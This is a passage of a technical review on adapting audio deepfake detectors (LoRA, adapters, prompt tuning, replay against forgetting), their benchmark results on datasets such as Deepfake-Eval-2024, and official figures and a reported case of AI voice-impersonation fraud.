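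| Update | 2019 LA | VCC 2020 | In-The-Wild | CFAD | OpenAI | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after the first dataset | 7.84% | 2.48% | 8.04% | 10.17% | 20.19% | 9.74% |
| Retraining on everything | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.29% | 8.01% | 0.00% | 1.77% |
| New clips only | 1.45% | 6.87% | 4.86% | 9.80% | 0.00% | 4.59% |
| New clips, penalty for changed outputs | 1.52% | 2.65% | 0.52% | 10.05% | 0.28% | 3.00% |
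| Replay, 512 random clips | 1.26% | 0.74% | 1.00% | 8.11% | 0.01% | 2.23% |
| Replay, 512 selected clips | 0.67% | 0.08% | 0.82% | 8.20% | 0.00% | 1.95% |

Training only on new clips hurt the detector most on VCC 2020, where its error ended up higher than before it had trained on any VCC 2020 clips. CFAD was hard for every method and accounts for 90% of the average error for full retraining. Without CFAD, the average error is 0.21% for full retraining, 0.39% for the better replay method and 3.29% for training only on new clips.

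Replay therefore came close to full retraining while storing only 0.6% of the 83,394 training clips in the first four datasets. The better version of replay uses an extra network branch to sort clips into groups and stores some from each, but random selection gave most of the benefit.

Forgetting can be much worse than this. Li, Li and Hong (2025), in *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, fine-tuned a WavLM detector on ASVspoof 2019 LA, then CFAD, then ASVspoof 5. Its error on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 2.6% to 8.5% and then 17.3%. A detector trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an error of 13.9%, so by the end the first round of training had no measurable benefit. Training on all three datasets together gave an error of 2.9%.

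Their own method stores a small pattern instead of old fakes. Adding this pattern to the features of real speech makes the old detector classify them as fake, and the method uses these altered features as a stand-in for old fakes. This held the error on ASVspoof 2019 to 2.4%, but the detector learned the newest dataset, ASVspoof 5, less well, with an error of 9.5% instead of 2.8%.

Xiao and Vu (2026), in *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, tested a longer series of 19 updates, each adding one synthesiser from MLAAD. Random replay gave low errors most consistently across three detectors, including wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. They also found that some new generators may not require an update. Ten of the synthesisers were trained on LJSpeech, a set of recordings by a single reader. After learning one or two of these synthesisers, the detectors usually caught the others with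 almost no errors. Synthesisers with different designs may pick up shared traces from the same training data, but the detectors may also partly have learned to recognise the reader's voice.

### Why a frozen model can still forget

Suppose a laboratory trains LoRA on one dataset and then continues training the same two matrices on another. For an input *x*, the adapted layer first computes $Wx + B_1A_1x$ and later $Wx + B_2A_2x$. Its output for an old clip has changed by

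$$(B_2A_2 - B_1A_1)\,x,$$

even though *W* is the same as before. Freezing *W* preserves the pretrained speech model, but that model alone was never a fake speech detector. What the detector learned about the old attacks is in $B_1A_1$ and the back end, and the second round of training overwrites both.

Training very few parameters doesn't prevent forgetting, as Gottardis, Tamiazzo and Milani (2026) found with a small convolutional detector in *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection*. They trained the detector on ASVspoof 2019, then adapted it separately to Fake-or-Real, In-The-Wild and ADD 2022, a Mandarin dataset. Before adaptation, it had an error of 9.74% on ASVspoof 2019 and did no better than chance on the new datasets.

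| What they trained | Trained parameters | Error on the new dataset | Error on ASVspoof 2019 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 11.1 million | 0.28% to 3.27% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| Normalisation layers | 10,000 | 4.02% to 9.15% | 28.8% to 52.2% |
| Separate added module | 21,000 | 6.96% to 11.37% | 9.74% |

Changing 0.09% of the parameters was enough to ruin the detector's accuracy on the old data. The added module had twice that many parameters but caused no forgetting, because the original network stayed intact. The error on old data is exactly the same as before, which implies that Gottardis and colleagues switched the module off for old clips. The module was the least accurate of the three on new data.

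### KanAdapter: retraining the same adapter

*KanAdapter* tested this kind of update on XLS-R, training with each method first on ASVspoof 2019 LA and then on ASVspoof 5 without replay. The first three columns give the error before and after the second round of training.

| Method | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.27% → 5.25% | 1.21% → 4.74% | 4.26% → 6.92% | 8.60% |
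| LoRA | 2.77% → 7.19% | 5.72% → 9.64% | 6.09% → 9.28% | 20.11% |
| AdaptFormer | 0.53% → 4.94% | 4.93% → 4.24% | 6.51% → 3.38% | 11.11% |
| KanAdapter | 0.34% → 0.86% | 1.32% → 3.59% | 5.93% → 2.76% | 6.75% |

LoRA's error on ASVspoof 2019 rose by 4.42 percentage points, slightly less than the 4.98 points for full fine-tuning, which does not support the paper's conclusion that LoRA is particularly prone to forgetting. LoRA finished with the highest error on that dataset, but it also started with the highest. The clearer problem is that LoRA learned the new dataset poorly, with an error of 20.11%. Its weak results in both rounds again suggest that its training settings were unsuitable.

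KanAdapter, the bottleneck adapter with trainable activation functions, did best on ASVspoof 5, and its error on ASVspoof 2019 rose by only 0.52 points. But on the transmitted speech of ASVspoof 2021 LA, its error rose by 2.27 points, while AdaptFormer's fell.

The paper attributes the low forgetting to the "localized" effect of KanAdapter's activation functions: a change made for one range of inputs supposedly leaves other ranges alone. That is true of the splines in the original Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which consist of separate pieces. KanAdapter replaces them with a ratio of polynomials, whose output depends on each coefficient $a_k$ as follows:

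$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k} = \frac{x^k}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}.$$

This is nonzero for every *x* except possibly zero, so adjusting a coefficient for new clips changes the function almost everywhere. The second round also retrains the adapter's two projection matrices, which affect all inputs.

KanAdapter may still forget less for another reason, such as starting from pretrained weights. The paper tests only one sequence of two datasets, as it acknowledges, and doesn't report the number of runs. Testing a second sequence and using several seeds would show whether the advantage is real.

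With any method, saving a copy of all the parameters trained in the first round would have preserved the original error on ASVspoof 2019, which was 2.77% for LoRA and 0.34% for KanAdapter. The LoRA copy would take about 36 MB.

### MoLEx: adding experts and retraining the router

Pan and colleagues updated their mixture of LoRA experts in the opposite direction, from ASVspoof 5 to ASVspoof 2019 LA. They added two new experts to each of the 12 transformer blocks and trained only the new experts and the routers. In a second version they also mixed in 10% of the ASVspoof 5 training data, and in a third they did the same with four new experts per block.

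| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 5.56% | 34.49% | 40.34% | 14.37% |
| Two new experts | 13.08% | 0.74% | 4.44% | 4.60% |
| Two new experts, 10% replay | 9.12% | 0.49% | 3.40% | 1.77% |
| Four new experts, 10% replay | 9.63% | 0.57% | 3.18% | 2.00% |

The update succeeded on the new data but more than doubled the error on the old data. The old experts remained, but the retrained routers could send old clips to the new experts or weight the old experts differently. A change in one block also alters the input to every later block. Recovering the old detector exactly would require restoring the old routers and switching off the new experts.

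Replay reversed just over half of the loss on ASVspoof 5 and also lowered the error on the new datasets. Replaying 10% of the ASVspoof 5 training set, which has 182,357 clips, added about 18,000 old clips to the 25,380 in the new dataset, so old clips made up about 42% of the training data for the update. Febrinanto and colleagues stored only 512 clips, though their detector and datasets were different.

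Pan and colleagues did not apply the same update to a detector with one LoRA or to a fully fine-tuned detector, so it is unclear whether a mixture of experts forgets less than simpler methods do.

### A separate adapter for each dataset

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Fake Audio Detection with Low-Rank Model Squeezing*, had already proposed keeping the adapters separate. They used an older type of detector, a convolutional network with hand-designed spectral features. They trained it on ASVspoof 2019 LA, froze it, and then trained one pair of low-rank matrices for ASVspoof 2015 and another for In-The-Wild. The "squeezing" in the title refers to storing these small matrices instead of a full new model for each dataset.

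The table shows the error rates after both updates.

| Method | ASVspoof 2019 LA | ASVspoof 2015 | In-The-Wild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 6.51% | 51.77% | 51.71% |
| Fine-tuning on each new dataset in turn | 35.31% | 45.13% | 1.39% |
| Separate low-rank matrices | 6.51% | 2.38% | 1.25% |

The 6.51% in the last row is the original model's result, because Zhang and colleagues used that model alone for ASVspoof 2019 clips. The other two figures show that LoRA could learn the new datasets about as well as fine-tuning. When the researchers updated the original model on only one new dataset, LoRA did better on ASVspoof 2015 (2.38% against 5.06%) and fine-tuning did better on In-The-Wild (0.75% against 1.25%). Both methods trained on a third of In-The-Wild and were tested on the rest, so these results do not measure performance on unseen attacks.

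The paper says that the method reduces storage by about 30 times, but by its own figures the reduction is about ten times, from 23.61 million parameters for a full model to 2.44 million for each pair of matrices. Storage for all three datasets, including the original model that both methods need, falls from 70.8 million parameters to 28.5 million. The saving would be greater with wav2vec 2.0, where a low-rank LoRA adapter is a much smaller share of the full model.

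The method's main limitation is that someone has to specify which dataset each clip comes from. A bank that receives a suspicious call doesn't know whether the voice is fake, let alone which generator made it.

### Choosing an adapter for an unknown clip

Choosing the wrong adapter can cancel the benefit of adapting. In *Domain-Incremental Learning for Generative Speech Enhancement*, Mulimani, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of four datasets to remove noise from speech recordings. When they specified the right adapter for each recording, the average quality score was 0.88, where higher is better. When the system instead ran each recording through all four adapters and picked the most confident output, the score fell to 0.76, below the 0.83 of the original model without any adapter. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models,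 which often did worse with an adapter for the wrong subject than with none.

Choosing between sets of parameters is not always this hard. Oh, Kong and Shin (2026), in *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, studied image classifiers, including deepfake detectors, with separately trained parameters for each domain. They chose between these sets using a statistical distance that needed no training. Accuracy was less than 2.7 points lower than with the right set always chosen. Their image domains may be easier to tell apart than speech generators, whose traces are faint and can disappear in a phone call.

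A detector could avoid the choice by running every adapter and flagging a clip if any of them calls it fake, but the false alarms would add up. If 20 adapters each wrongly flagged 1% of real clips, and their errors were independent, together they would flag

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

In practice the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but each clip would still need up to 20 passes through the speech model.

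Adapters can also be combined. *DevFD* (2025), a detector of forged faces, adds a LoRA module for each new type of forgery and pools the outputs of all the modules when an image is of an unknown type. *R²M* (2025) merges the weights of specialised image detectors into a single model. It reports that plain averaging keeps what the detectors have learned in common about real images but weakens the cues specific to each generator.

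The problem is even harder for an unseen attack, because no adapter exists for it. The best choice might be the adapter for a similar generator, or the original detector. None of these experiments measures how well a speech detector would make that choice.

### Updating with only a few clips

A laboratory with access to a new generator can make as many training clips as it needs, but one that has only recordings from an actual fraud may have just a handful. Oiso and colleagues studied the second case in 2024 with prompt tuning, which trains only a few added vectors. They took a public detector (wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA) and adapted it to In-The-Wild. The error rates are means of 12 runs, except for the unadapted detector, which needs only one run.

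| What Oiso and colleagues trained | 10 clips | 50 clips | 100 clips | 1,000 clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Five prompts | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Five prompts and last layer | 10.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 8.61% |
| All parameters | 11.4% | 5.48% | 3.49% | 0.88% |
| All parameters and five prompts | 11.1% | 4.23% | 3.16% | 1.00% |

Prompts alone helped a little with ten clips and hardly any more with 1,000. Full fine-tuning was much better with 50 or more clips. With 50 clips from other datasets, the effect of prompts varied widely. The error fell from 16.8% to 7.19% on the English part of VCC 2020 but rose from 0.84% to 2.53% on ASVspoof 2021 LA. The VCC 2020 test has only 42 real clips, so each one counts for 2.4 percentage points.

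The experiment also used far more labelled data than the table shows. For each setting, Oiso and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate and other options and kept the one that did best on a development set. For In-The-Wild, that set had 6,356 labelled clips. Someone with only ten labelled clips could not choose the options this way.

In *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same kind of detector without such a large development set. They used ten real and ten fake clips from In-The-Wild, holding out 30% of them to decide when to stop training. The error rose from 11.19% to 24.34%. With 100 clips of each kind, it fell to 4.71% instead.

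Besides the amount of data, batch size and learning rate may have contributed to this difference. According to the paper, both versions took only eight or nine training steps, but the ten-clip update used batches of four clips and the larger one used batches of 64. The learning rate of 0.0001 was ten times the rate common in full fine-tuning. With batches as small as four, a few steps in a bad direction could do a lot of damage, so a lower rate might have made the ten-clip update safer.

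Garg and colleagues' own method updates the detector without changing its weights. It combines the features of the few labelled clips into one typical vector for real speech and one for fake speech, then compares each new clip with both. With ten clips of each kind, it lowered the error on Japanese speech from 22.15% to 15.03%, but its error on In-The-Wild was 18.56%, worse than the unadapted detector's.

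Neither study tested LoRA, which can change the model more than prompts can and might do better with 50 or 100 clips. Neither measured how well the updated detectors still caught the old attacks. If a laboratory trains only prompts, it can restore the original detector exactly by removing them, but after full fine-tuning it needs a saved copy of the whole model.

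## Tests on fakes in circulation and on newer kinds of detector

Researchers made most of the fakes in this field's datasets, often from clean studio speech. Fakes that circulate online come from a wider range of tools, and people may add music or compress them several times before anyone checks them. Detectors trained only on research datasets have done badly on such recordings. Training on similar recordings helps a great deal, but few studies test whether the choice of which parameters to train matters.

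### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, that people had flagged during 2024 as possibly AI-made. The recordings came from posts on X and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service that at first served journalists and fact-checkers. Because someone had suspected each recording, the real ones include many hard cases too.

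A team of seven labelled the recordings by looking for original sources and reports from fact-checkers. When these were inconclusive, the team labelled audio as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. This rule can leave out fakes that fool commercial detectors, which makes the dataset easier for detectors than the mix of fakes in circulation.

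The researchers tested three published detectors on four-second segments. AASIST and RawNet2, an older network that processes raw waveforms, do not use a speech foundation model. P3 is a fully fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 detector that was also trained on vocoded speech, which is real speech that software has broken down into acoustic features and rebuilt. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The equal error rates come from *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

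| Detector | Parameters | AUC, ASVspoof 2019 LA | AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning on it | EER before | EER after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AASIST | 0.3 million | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 55.22% | 16.99% |
| RawNet2 | 18 million | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 48.20% | 20.91% |
| P3 | 317 million | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 43.00% | 15.38% |

Before fine-tuning, P3 labelled almost every segment as fake. Fine-tuning on 60% of the dataset, about 34 hours of audio, recovered most of the lost accuracy. AASIST came within 1.6 points of P3 with a thousandth of the parameters, so on this test the right training data mattered far more than a large pretrained model.

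These results don't measure performance on unseen attacks. The training and test parts come from the same websites and year, and nobody knows which generators made most of the fakes, so many attacks probably occur in both.

The best commercial detector was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for the fine-tuned P3. Chandra and colleagues infer that companies' main advantage may be better training data. They acknowledge that their labelling rule favours commercial detectors, so the true gap may be smaller.

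Even after fine-tuning, the three open detectors had weaknesses that a fraudster could exploit. Background music lowered their accuracy by 18% and made them miss more fakes. Their accuracy was 7% lower on languages other than English and 35% lower on silent segments. Adapting the model cannot fix the last problem, because a silent segment contains no speech to judge.

### WaveSP-Net

*WaveSP-Net* (Xuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower error on this dataset using a frozen speech model, XLS-R (0.3B), and a form of prompt tuning. Oiso and colleagues added five prompts near the start of the network, whereas WaveSP-Net has ten separate prompts in each of the 24 transformer blocks. Six of the ten are ordinary trainable vectors, and the other four go through three further steps.

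1. A pair of trainable filters splits each prompt into a coarse part and a part with fine detail. This is a wavelet transform, a standard tool in signal processing.
2. Training updates only a random 10% of the positions in the result.
3. A second pair of trainable filters turns the result back into prompts, which enter the transformer block alongside the speech vectors.

The detector has 4.146 million trainable parameters, 1.3% of its total. The prompts account for 24 × 10 × 1,024 = 245,760 of these, and the wavelet filters for about a thousand. Nearly all the others are in the back end, which uses Mamba, a type of network designed for long sequences.

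The table compares published error rates on four-second segments of Deepfake-Eval-2024, after training on the same dataset.

| Detector | Adaptation | Trained parameters | EER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaveSP-Net | wavelet prompts | 4.1 million | 10.58% |
| Same front end and back end | ordinary prompts | 4.1 million | 20.40% |
| P3 | full fine-tuning | 317 million | 15.38% |
| XLS-R (1B), from Ge and colleagues | full fine-tuning, twice | 965 million | 11.85% |

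WaveSP-Net had the lowest error, but the comparison with full fine-tuning isn't controlled. Xuan and colleagues did not fully fine-tune XLS-R (0.3B) with their own back end, and the two fully fine-tuned detectors use different speech models and a much simpler back end. Clip length also favours WaveSP-Net, which was trained on four-second clips, whereas Ge and colleagues trained on clips of up to 13 seconds.

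The large effect of the wavelet filters is also odd. By the paper's equations, the prompts are the same for every recording, so the filters never process any sound. After training, one could compute the four filtered prompts once and store them as ordinary vectors without changing the detector's output. Ordinary prompts could therefore represent the same detector, so their error of 20.40% must come from their training, not a lack of capacity. The filters may make training easier, or the ordinary prompts may have needed a different learning rate.

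Chance may also have contributed, since each result comes from one run. Xuan and colleagues tried eight combinations of update share and number of wavelet prompts. The errors ranged from 10.58% to 14.86%, with no clear pattern, and averaged 12.7%. The average is the fairer estimate because the published comparison uses test results. It is still well below P3's error but no longer below the larger model's 11.85%.

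Xuan and colleagues also tested on SpoofCeleb, a dataset of celebrity speech whose training and test attacks don't overlap. WaveSP-Net had an error of 0.13%, and ordinary prompts had 0.26%. So the detector that did badly on Deepfake-Eval-2024 made very few errors on unseen attacks when the recordings came from a familiar source. The comparison didn't include a fully fine-tuned speech model.

*Detect All-Type Deepfake Audio* compares wavelet prompts directly with full fine-tuning. Its simpler version of these prompts, which has no trainable filters, did better than full fine-tuning across speech, singing, music and other sounds. Prompt tuning trained 458 times fewer parameters. This is better evidence for wavelet prompts than the WaveSP-Net comparison, although it concerns a broader task than detecting fake speech.

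### AntiDeepfake: more data for the whole model

By contrast, Ge and colleagues, from Junichi Yamagishi's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, updated every parameter of several speech models on about 74,000 hours of labelled audio in over 100 languages. They call this extra stage "post-training" because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on a particular dataset. They released the resulting models as AntiDeepfake.

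About 56,000 hours were real speech, mostly from audiobooks. The other 18,000 were text-to-speech, voice conversion, vocoded speech, low-quality recordings cleaned up by software, and speech rebuilt from heavily compressed audio. The last three types contain traces similar to those in deepfakes and are easy to produce in large amounts, though most aren't deepfakes in the usual sense. For most models the learning rate peaked at 0.0000001, a hundredth of the rate in the main comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning, so each step changed the model very little. Training used eight H100 data-centre GPUs.

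Post-training worked very well on In-The-Wild, which was not in the training data. A wav2vec 2.0 model with 317 million parameters had an error of 1.91%, and XLS-R (2B), with 2.2 billion, had an error of 1.23%. But on Deepfake-Eval-2024, without training on that dataset, the wav2vec 2.0 family still had errors between 26% and 33%.

Ge and colleagues then fully fine-tuned the models, with and without prior post-training, on the training part of Deepfake-Eval-2024. MMS is another multilingual family of wav2vec 2.0 models.

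| Model | Parameters | 4-second clips, without post-training | 4-second clips, with | 50-second clips, without | 50-second clips, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 million | 24.42% | 19.56% | 21.51% | 11.37% |
| MMS-300M | 317 million | 19.77% | 17.15% | 12.29% | 10.75% |
| MMS-1B | 965 million | 19.86% | 12.11% | 11.52% | 9.37% |
| XLS-R (1B) | 965 million | 19.95% | 11.85% | 11.21% | 8.29% |
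| XLS-R (2B) | 2.2 billion | 12.88% | 12.14% | 9.98% | 9.68% |

Post-training lowered the error in 23 of 25 comparisons across five clip lengths, though it barely helped the largest model. Longer clips helped about as much. Without post-training, the error of XLS-R (1B) fell from 19.95% on four-second clips to 10.63% on 30-second clips, partly because a longer clip is less likely to be mostly silence. A service that can wait for 30 seconds of speech may therefore gain as much accuracy as it would from post-training on 74,000 hours of audio.

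### Data volume or method of adaptation?

On In-The-Wild, training data seems to matter more than the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the three studies that trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, the two methods differed by less than four points, while the post-trained model of the same size beat all their fully fine-tuned detectors by at least six. Some of that gain could come from speakers who appear in both datasets, since the post-training data included large collections of celebrity speech and In-The-Wild also features well-known people.

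On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the training data's similarity to the test material mattered more than its volume. AASIST, which has 0.3 million parameters, reached an error rate of 16.99% after training on about 34 hours of similar recordings. XLS-R (2B) still had an error rate of 25.78% after training on 74,000 hours of other audio.

The adaptation method's contribution there is harder to judge. For models with about 317 million parameters, post-training lowered the error on four-second clips by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while replacing ordinary prompts with wavelet prompts lowered it by 9.8. The larger drop, however, depends on the best of several runs. Ordinary prompts did about as well as full fine-tuning without post-training, so training fewer parameters brought no benefit in itself.

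No study separates the two factors. Ge and colleagues tried only full fine-tuning, and Xuan and colleagues tried only prompts and did not start from a post-trained model. Daumain and colleagues came closest by comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA experts on a large training set, but they did not vary the amount of data. Since the AntiDeepfake weights are public, a laboratory could adapt both the original and the post-trained XLS-R with prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same back end and clip length. I expect the methods to differ less when they start from the post-trained model, because it has already learned most of what it would learn from adaptation.

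### Emotional speech

Standard datasets contain mostly neutral speech, but a fraudster may want a voice that sounds frightened or angry. *AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of about 260 hours with 21 attacks and five emotional states: neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised. Some of the speech comes from actors and some from podcasts. The attacks include audio language models, which are text-generating models that also accept sound and, in some cases, produce speech.

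The table shows error rates for three fully fine-tuned XLS-R detectors and for Voxtral, a three-billion-parameter audio language model that Mahapatra and colleagues adapted with LoRA. Unlike the other two XLS-R detectors, ProSDD also learns to predict features of the speaker's voice and intonation.

| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2019: same dataset | ASVspoof 5 | AffectDF | Trained on AffectDF: ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | Same dataset |
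| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLSR-SLS | 0.56% | 25.43% | 44.91% | 64.83% | 56.54% | 36.20% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 0.20% | 15.54% | 29.78% | 46.47% | 47.67% | 41.60% |
| ProSDD | 0.42% | 16.14% | 31.04% | 58.15% | 63.16% | 48.14% |
| Voxtral, LoRA | 3.05% | 20.67% | 26.15% | 19.52% | 56.54% | 26.09% |

Mahapatra and colleagues' results for each emotion only weakly support their conclusion that emotion stops detectors from generalising. Of the six detectors they trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on each emotion, three did worst on neutral speech. XLSR-SLS had an error of 59.94% on neutral clips and 31.87% on angry ones. If emotion were the main difficulty, neutral clips should have been the easiest. New generators and new recording conditions are more likely causes.

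XLSR-Mamba and ProSDD did worse on the AffectDF test when trained on AffectDF than when trained on ASVspoof 2019. AffectDF's training part has only four speakers and 6,000 real clips, all of them acted, while the test part adds podcast speech and new attacks. A large model can easily learn the peculiarities of four voices. RawNet2, the simplest detector in the study, did best of those trained on AffectDF, with an error of 23.17%.

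Voxtral also generalized better from the narrow training data. After training on AffectDF, its error on ASVspoof 2019 was 19.52%, compared with 46% to 65% for the XLS-R detectors. This is consistent with LoRA protecting a model from overfitting to a few speakers, but Voxtral is also about ten times as large and was pretrained differently. Mahapatra and colleagues adapted Voxtral only with LoRA and the XLS-R detectors only with full fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Voxtral's advantage disappeared on ASVspoof 5, where its error is identical to that of XLSR-SLS to two decimal places, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

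Detectors with the same foundation model and training data can still perform very differently. After training on ASVspoof 5, XLSR-Mamba and ProSDD had similar error rates on that dataset, 7.27% and 7.38%. On AffectDF, the error rate was 35.27% for XLSR-Mamba and 12.49% for ProSDD.

### Audio language models

An audio language model can act as a detector when given a clip and asked whether the speech is real. Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* with Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, whose language models have about 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used several prompts, including one that described typical signs of fake speech, such as a monotonous tone.

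Without fine-tuning, the models got 34% to 50% of answers right on a test set drawn from ASVspoof 2019. Half the clips were fake, so this was no better than guessing. Training rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices with only 5,160 clips raised SALMONN's accuracy to as much as 98%.

The improvement did not carry over to In-The-Wild, where the best adapted model reached 66% accuracy. About 63% of the clips in that dataset are real, so a detector that always answered "real" would do nearly as well. Qwen2-Audio had also reached 66% with one of the questions before adaptation. After LoRA training on a single question, its accuracy fell to 36–38%, close to the 37% share of fakes, so it was labelling almost everything fake.

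Chuchra and colleagues describe their language models as comparable to or better than classical detectors, but on In-The-Wild they compared them only with older detectors that have no wav2vec-type front end. In earlier studies, fully fine-tuned and LoRA-adapted wav2vec detectors had EERs of roughly 8% to 14% on this dataset, equivalent to an accuracy of 86% to 92%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the EERs use the ideal threshold for the test data and a model that answers in words has no adjustable threshold. But that does not easily explain a gap of at least 20 points in accuracy.

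Mahapatra and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by comparing the probabilities Voxtral assigned to the answers "0" and "1" to give each clip a score. Fine-tuned with LoRA on the same training dataset, Voxtral had an error of 3.05% on ASVspoof 2019, about 15 times that of XLSR-Mamba. It did better than XLSR-Mamba only on AffectDF.

Neither study fully fine-tuned a language model, probably because of the memory needed. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, updating 13 billion parameters takes about 208 GB, excluding activations. LoRA makes these experiments possible on ordinary research hardware, but without a comparison with full fine-tuning, there is no way to tell whether poor generalisation comes from LoRA, the language models or the small training sets.

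### The Speech DF Arena leaderboard

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard that scores detectors on 14 existing test sets, including In-The-Wild and ASVspoof 5 but not Deepfake-Eval-2024. In the first round, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an average error of 18.02%. Its error was 0.22% on ASVspoof 2019 and 46.12% on SONAR, a collection of fakes from newer text-to-speech systems.

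The leaderboard ranks detectors by pooled EER, which applies one threshold to all the datasets. This is stricter than averaging the separate EERs, because a detector's scores may be higher on some datasets than on others. Speech DF Arena reports a corrected result for the commercial detector Whispeak of 3.17% on average but 8.06% when pooled. The pooled figure is therefore more relevant to a bank that has to choose one threshold for all its callers.

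Modulate (2026) reports that its own detector ranked first on the leaderboard on 19 August 2026, with an average error of 1.104%, followed by systems from two other companies, Hiya and Resemble AI. The leaderboard's table lists error rates, accuracy and F1 scores (another measure of accuracy) but not training methods, so readers cannot tell from it whether a company used full fine-tuning or a lighter method.

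The training method of one other strong entry is public. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), by the Amphion Team, reports a pooled error of 1.454%, lower than that of any other public system when the paper appeared in July. The detector combines w2v-BERT 2.0, a 24-block relative of wav2vec 2.0, with a fairly simple back end. The team trained the whole detector together, without adapters or LoRA. They used 14 datasets with about 4.6 million fake clips, 200 times as many as in the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set, and added real speech from five more datasets. In each pass through the data, they took the same number of clips from each known attack so that the largest datasets would not dominate. They also added noise, echoes, compression and lost packets.

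This result is consistent with varied training data mattering a lot, but it is weak evidence about performance on unseen attacks. Ten of the leaderboard's 14 test sets come from datasets that also supplied training data for *Teffic-Audio*. The older open systems had mostly trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, so the drop from 18% to below 2% may come largely from training on the same corpora used for testing. The team also didn't train a LoRA version on the same data, so the result doesn't show that full fine-tuning was necessary.

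Keeping test labels private can stop developers from tuning their systems to the answers. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes Podonos, a newer leaderboard that does this. However, the leaderboard's test set draws on VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, three well-known speech collections that many detectors were trained on. A summary of *RADAR Challenge 2026* on Fraunhofer AISEC's website describes a contest with a blind test of multilingual speech altered by compression, noise and echoes. Systems that did well in the development phase did not consistently do well on the blind test.

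## What cheaper adaptation changes for voice fraud and impersonation

Criminals use cloned voices to pose as relatives, executives and officials. Cheaper adaptation lets more organisations tune a detector to their own calls or recordings. But fake calls are still rare compared with genuine ones, and examples of new attacks are still hard to collect. These problems probably limit detectors more than the cost of training does.

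### Voice fraud in official figures

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares some of them with all complaints of the same type, using figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment, sometimes by phone as well as by email.

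| Type of crime | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |

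These figures cover every use of AI, including chatbot text and fake video, not just voice cloning. The closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

Losses from cloned voices could be much higher than reported, because victims who never suspect a clone don't report one. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. It points out that total losses from investment fraud are far larger than the losses in complaints that mention AI. This is weak evidence, because the gap would also exist if most of these frauds used no AI. Some complaints may also blame AI wrongly, since a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's voice for their child's.

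### Executives, officials and relatives

In November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges in a New York case against three people accused of taking more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. The defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report.

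1. An employee received an email that appeared to come from the CEO and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
2. In a phone or video call, the group used AI to imitate the CEO's voice and sometimes the CEO's face.
3. The supposed CEO told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm, whom the group also impersonated.
4. The supposed lawyer told the employee to wire the money.

The alleged losses include $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank, $4.8 million at a Missouri hospital system and $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The defendants were awaiting extradition in November, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

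The $129 million is more than four times what the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The indictment covers a longer period and includes victims outside the United States, but a single case of this size suggests that the complaint figures leave out a lot of losses.

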